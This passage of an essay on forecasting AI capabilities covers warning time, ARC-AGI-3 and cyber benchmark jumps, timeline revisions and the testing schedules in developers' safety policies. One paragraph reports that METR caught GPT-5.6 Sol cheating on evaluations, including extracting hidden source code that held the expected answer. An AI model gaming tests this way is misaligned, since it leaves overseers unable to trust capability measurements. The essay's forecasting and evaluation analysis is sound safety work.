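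If compute accounts for half of progress, the pace rises to 1.5 units a year and the median falls to 16 months. If a government halves the growth rate, the median rises to four years under Wright's law but stays at two under Moore's law. Since past data don't show which law is right, a cautious planner should use Wright's law for a planned acceleration and Moore's law for a planned slowdown, even though switching between them is scientifically inconsistent.

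### What more inference can reveal

Spending heavily on inference for each task today can lengthen warning time, because it shows what will be affordable later. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates, a task that costs 100 times too much for ordinary users becomes affordable in about 22 months. If they fall five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, this takes two to three years. By Ord's exchange rate between inference and training, testing a model with ten times the usual inference also roughly previews what 100 times more RL compute would achieve at today's running cost.

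Falling prices can be used to predict only when a capability will spread, and a government or a rich criminal group can pay the high price now. Using extra inference compute to preview future capabilities also misses tasks that only more RL would make possible.

Inference compute can also shorten warning time, because people can make a released model more capable by using more compute on each task. In the worked example, if the extra compute adds 0.5 units, the remaining distance to the threshold falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and the chance of passing it within a year rises from 6% to 17%. A developer that tested the model only at the ordinary compute budget would miss this increase.

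Sometimes a model's score improves without more inference compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of changing the harness around an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the earliest messages once a game's history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's own runs, keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, about as much as o1 gained on AIME from ten times more inference. The two benchmarks are very different, but a gain of that size after training is a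 serious problem for anyone who treats a test score as a model's final level.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 70%

The record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, is a good test of how much warning a forecast could have given, although skill at these games isn't dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, lists scores between 0.1% and 0.5% for the leading models and describes the benchmark as the only unsaturated one for general agentic intelligence. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November.

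| OpenAI model | Score reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 0.4% | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 0.9 |

In March, a learning-curve forecast was impossible because the benchmark had no history. By the end of July, there were two changes in score between OpenAI models, 0.7 and 3.0 in log-odds. With each release treated as one step, the random walk model gives a median of 35% for the next model and a 41% chance that it passes 50%, which happened five weeks later. That is quite a good forecast, but the 90% interval runs from practically 0% to practically 100%, so much of its accuracy was luck. ARC Prize also made its scoring more generous in April, so the GPT-5.4 score may not be strictly comparable.

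People did somewhat better than this. Around the middle of June, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a small prediction market, gave a 15% chance of success before July and 52% before January 2027. The market's median was close to the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra's score came about four months earlier. The outcome was well within the range the traders considered likely, so it isn't evidence of bad calibration. However, someone who planned for the median would have lost four of the six and a half months they were counting on.

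An earlier sign also came in March, when *ARC-AGI-3* reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. The model could evidently perceive the game and play it well once it had a way to manage its own history. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, and *ARC-AGI-3* treats the contrast as proof that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of general progress. For a forecaster, the result was also a hint that some of the difficulty would disappear as soon as developers built better memory into their products. The paper itself predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in those products.

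Scores still depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its reasoning between requests, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with such a setup. A 90% threshold would therefore have been reached in September with the adapter, but not yet with the standard harness. Cost doesn't reliably indicate which setup is stronger. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, because more reasoning let it finish the games in fewer moves.

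### Claude Mythos Preview: seven months early

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is dangerous in itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write code to exploit a known flaw. It found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

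A surprise of seven months is large, but the random walk model allows for it. At 1.0 unit a year, seven months of progress is 0.58 units, and the worked example gives about a one-in-seven chance that capability will be at least that far ahead of the forecast after a year. Mythos Preview could therefore have fallen within a forecaster's honest error bars, but it would still have left too little time for any plan with less than seven months of slack.

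The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. For a threshold three doublings away, the revision cut the expected wait from 24 months to about 14. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend.

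Some observers doubted that Mythos Preview was a leap, partly because some tests used an earlier internal version that was close to GPT-5.5. Many benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. New benchmarks with harder exploits revealed the gap. A forecaster watching only the old benchmarks would have seen scores level off while progress was speeding up.

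The restricted release created some warning time. Anthropic's partners used the model to find flaws in their own software, and the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If that lag holds, defenders have some months between the first model with a capability and the first one that American developers can't restrict. However, the estimate is an average across capabilities, and theft of a model could eliminate the lag.

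### A forecast that lasted three months

The AI Futures Project, best known for its AI 2027 scenario, revises its forecasts in public several times a year, so its record is unusually easy to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

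The next revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had previously given a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029, so in August his median was more than 28 months away. By November the end of 2027 was less than 14 months away, so the expected warning time had fallen by at least half in three months.

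The main cause was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive model from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One such miss proves little, because events given a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times. The speed-up is also an estimate based on partly redacted evidence. Still, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the miss came from a fault in their model rather than bad luck, and started looking for it. They had been more confident in August because they had better methods for fitting past data, but those methods did not help when the pace of progress changed.

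The two November methods also give different dates. The main model, restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that workers report from using AI gives mid-2028. A planner who took both seriously would have between three and about 20 months of warning, and would need to decide now what could be done in three months.

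### From a score to a danger

All three cases treat the threshold as a known number. For a dangerous capability, nobody knows which score corresponds to real harm, and this uncertainty makes an early arrival more likely. Suppose the true threshold in the worked example is 2.0 units away on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median date stays at two years, but the chance of being past the threshold after one year rises from 6% to about 10%.

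A model can also become much more dangerous suddenly while its scores rise steadily. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of attempts but can exploit only 5% of those flaws, the attack works 4% of the time. If the model improves enough to exploit 60% of them, the attack works 48% of the time, even if the model is no better at finding flaws. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them.

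The evidence on finding software flaws is hard to interpret because there is no unsaturated benchmark for it. The spike in recorded vulnerabilities coincided with up to $100 million in free credits for Anthropic's partners, so more spending could explain much of it. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Rob Wiblin is evenly split on whether people have overstated the model's abilities. He points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the available benchmarks don't try to measure what worried people most, the discovery of serious new flaws in important software. He adds that straight lines on graphs are compatible with huge jumps in practical impact.

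Models can make capability measurements unreliable by cheating on the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. Forecasters can't simply drop the affected tasks, because skill at getting around restrictions is arguably part of what makes a model dangerous.

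Even when a threshold is stated in plain words, it can be hard to tell whether AI has crossed it. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses a prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During a run of new theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the answer more ambiguous.

### When developers test

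Developers' safety frameworks mostly define thresholds by capability and schedule tests by events or dates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that they typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, describes its thresholds in terms such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making a biological weapon. It says Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In addition to testing individual models, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

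Whether three to six months is short enough depends on how close the last test was to the threshold. For the worked example, this is the margin a developer needs in order to keep the chance of an unnoticed crossing before the next test to 5%:

| Time to next test | Expected progress | Margin needed | Margin in months of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.74 | 9 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 1.21 | 14 |
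| 12 months | 1.00 | 2.05 | 25 |

With tests every six months, the developer should therefore act once the threshold is about 14 months away on trend. If safeguards take another six months to put in place, the developer has to look a year ahead and act when the threshold is 25 months away. A six-month interval is defensible with a margin of that size but otherwise much too long. Somebody who checked ARC-AGI-3 only in March and September would have seen the score rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

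Testing every new model before release helps a great deal, because most jumps in capability come with a new model. It doesn't cover use inside the company before release, or improvements that come after release, such as OpenAI's two settings.

A framework could also require new tests after every fourfold increase in training compute. At the growth rates of 2024 and 2025, that would mean a test every 10 to 12 months, but a developer that scaled up tenfold in seven months would have to test after about four. This rule adapts well if progress follows compute, as in Wright's law, but if better methods drive progress instead, capability could pass the threshold without a test. A calendar rule can require a test too late when compute grows quickly, so a framework should require one when either the compute or the calendar trigger is reached, whichever comes first.

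Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to apply a trigger based on the pace of progress. One way to meet the threshold is for capabilities to advance at "double the rate of progress" seen without significant help from AI, with AI plausibly a substantial cause. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models. In the worked example, a change from 1.0 to 2.0 units a year would take about nine months to detect at two standard errors, and capability would rise by 1.5 units in that time. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval that includes values above and below two. The policy sensibly also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, so the company doesn't have to wait for statistical confirmation.

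Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time and agreeing in advance on concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as an AI system completing a multi-week software project on its own. Two working weeks is 80 hours, and a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles every three to four months would reach 80 hours between October 2026 and January 2027. That trigger may already have been met, but METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so checking will require longer tests.
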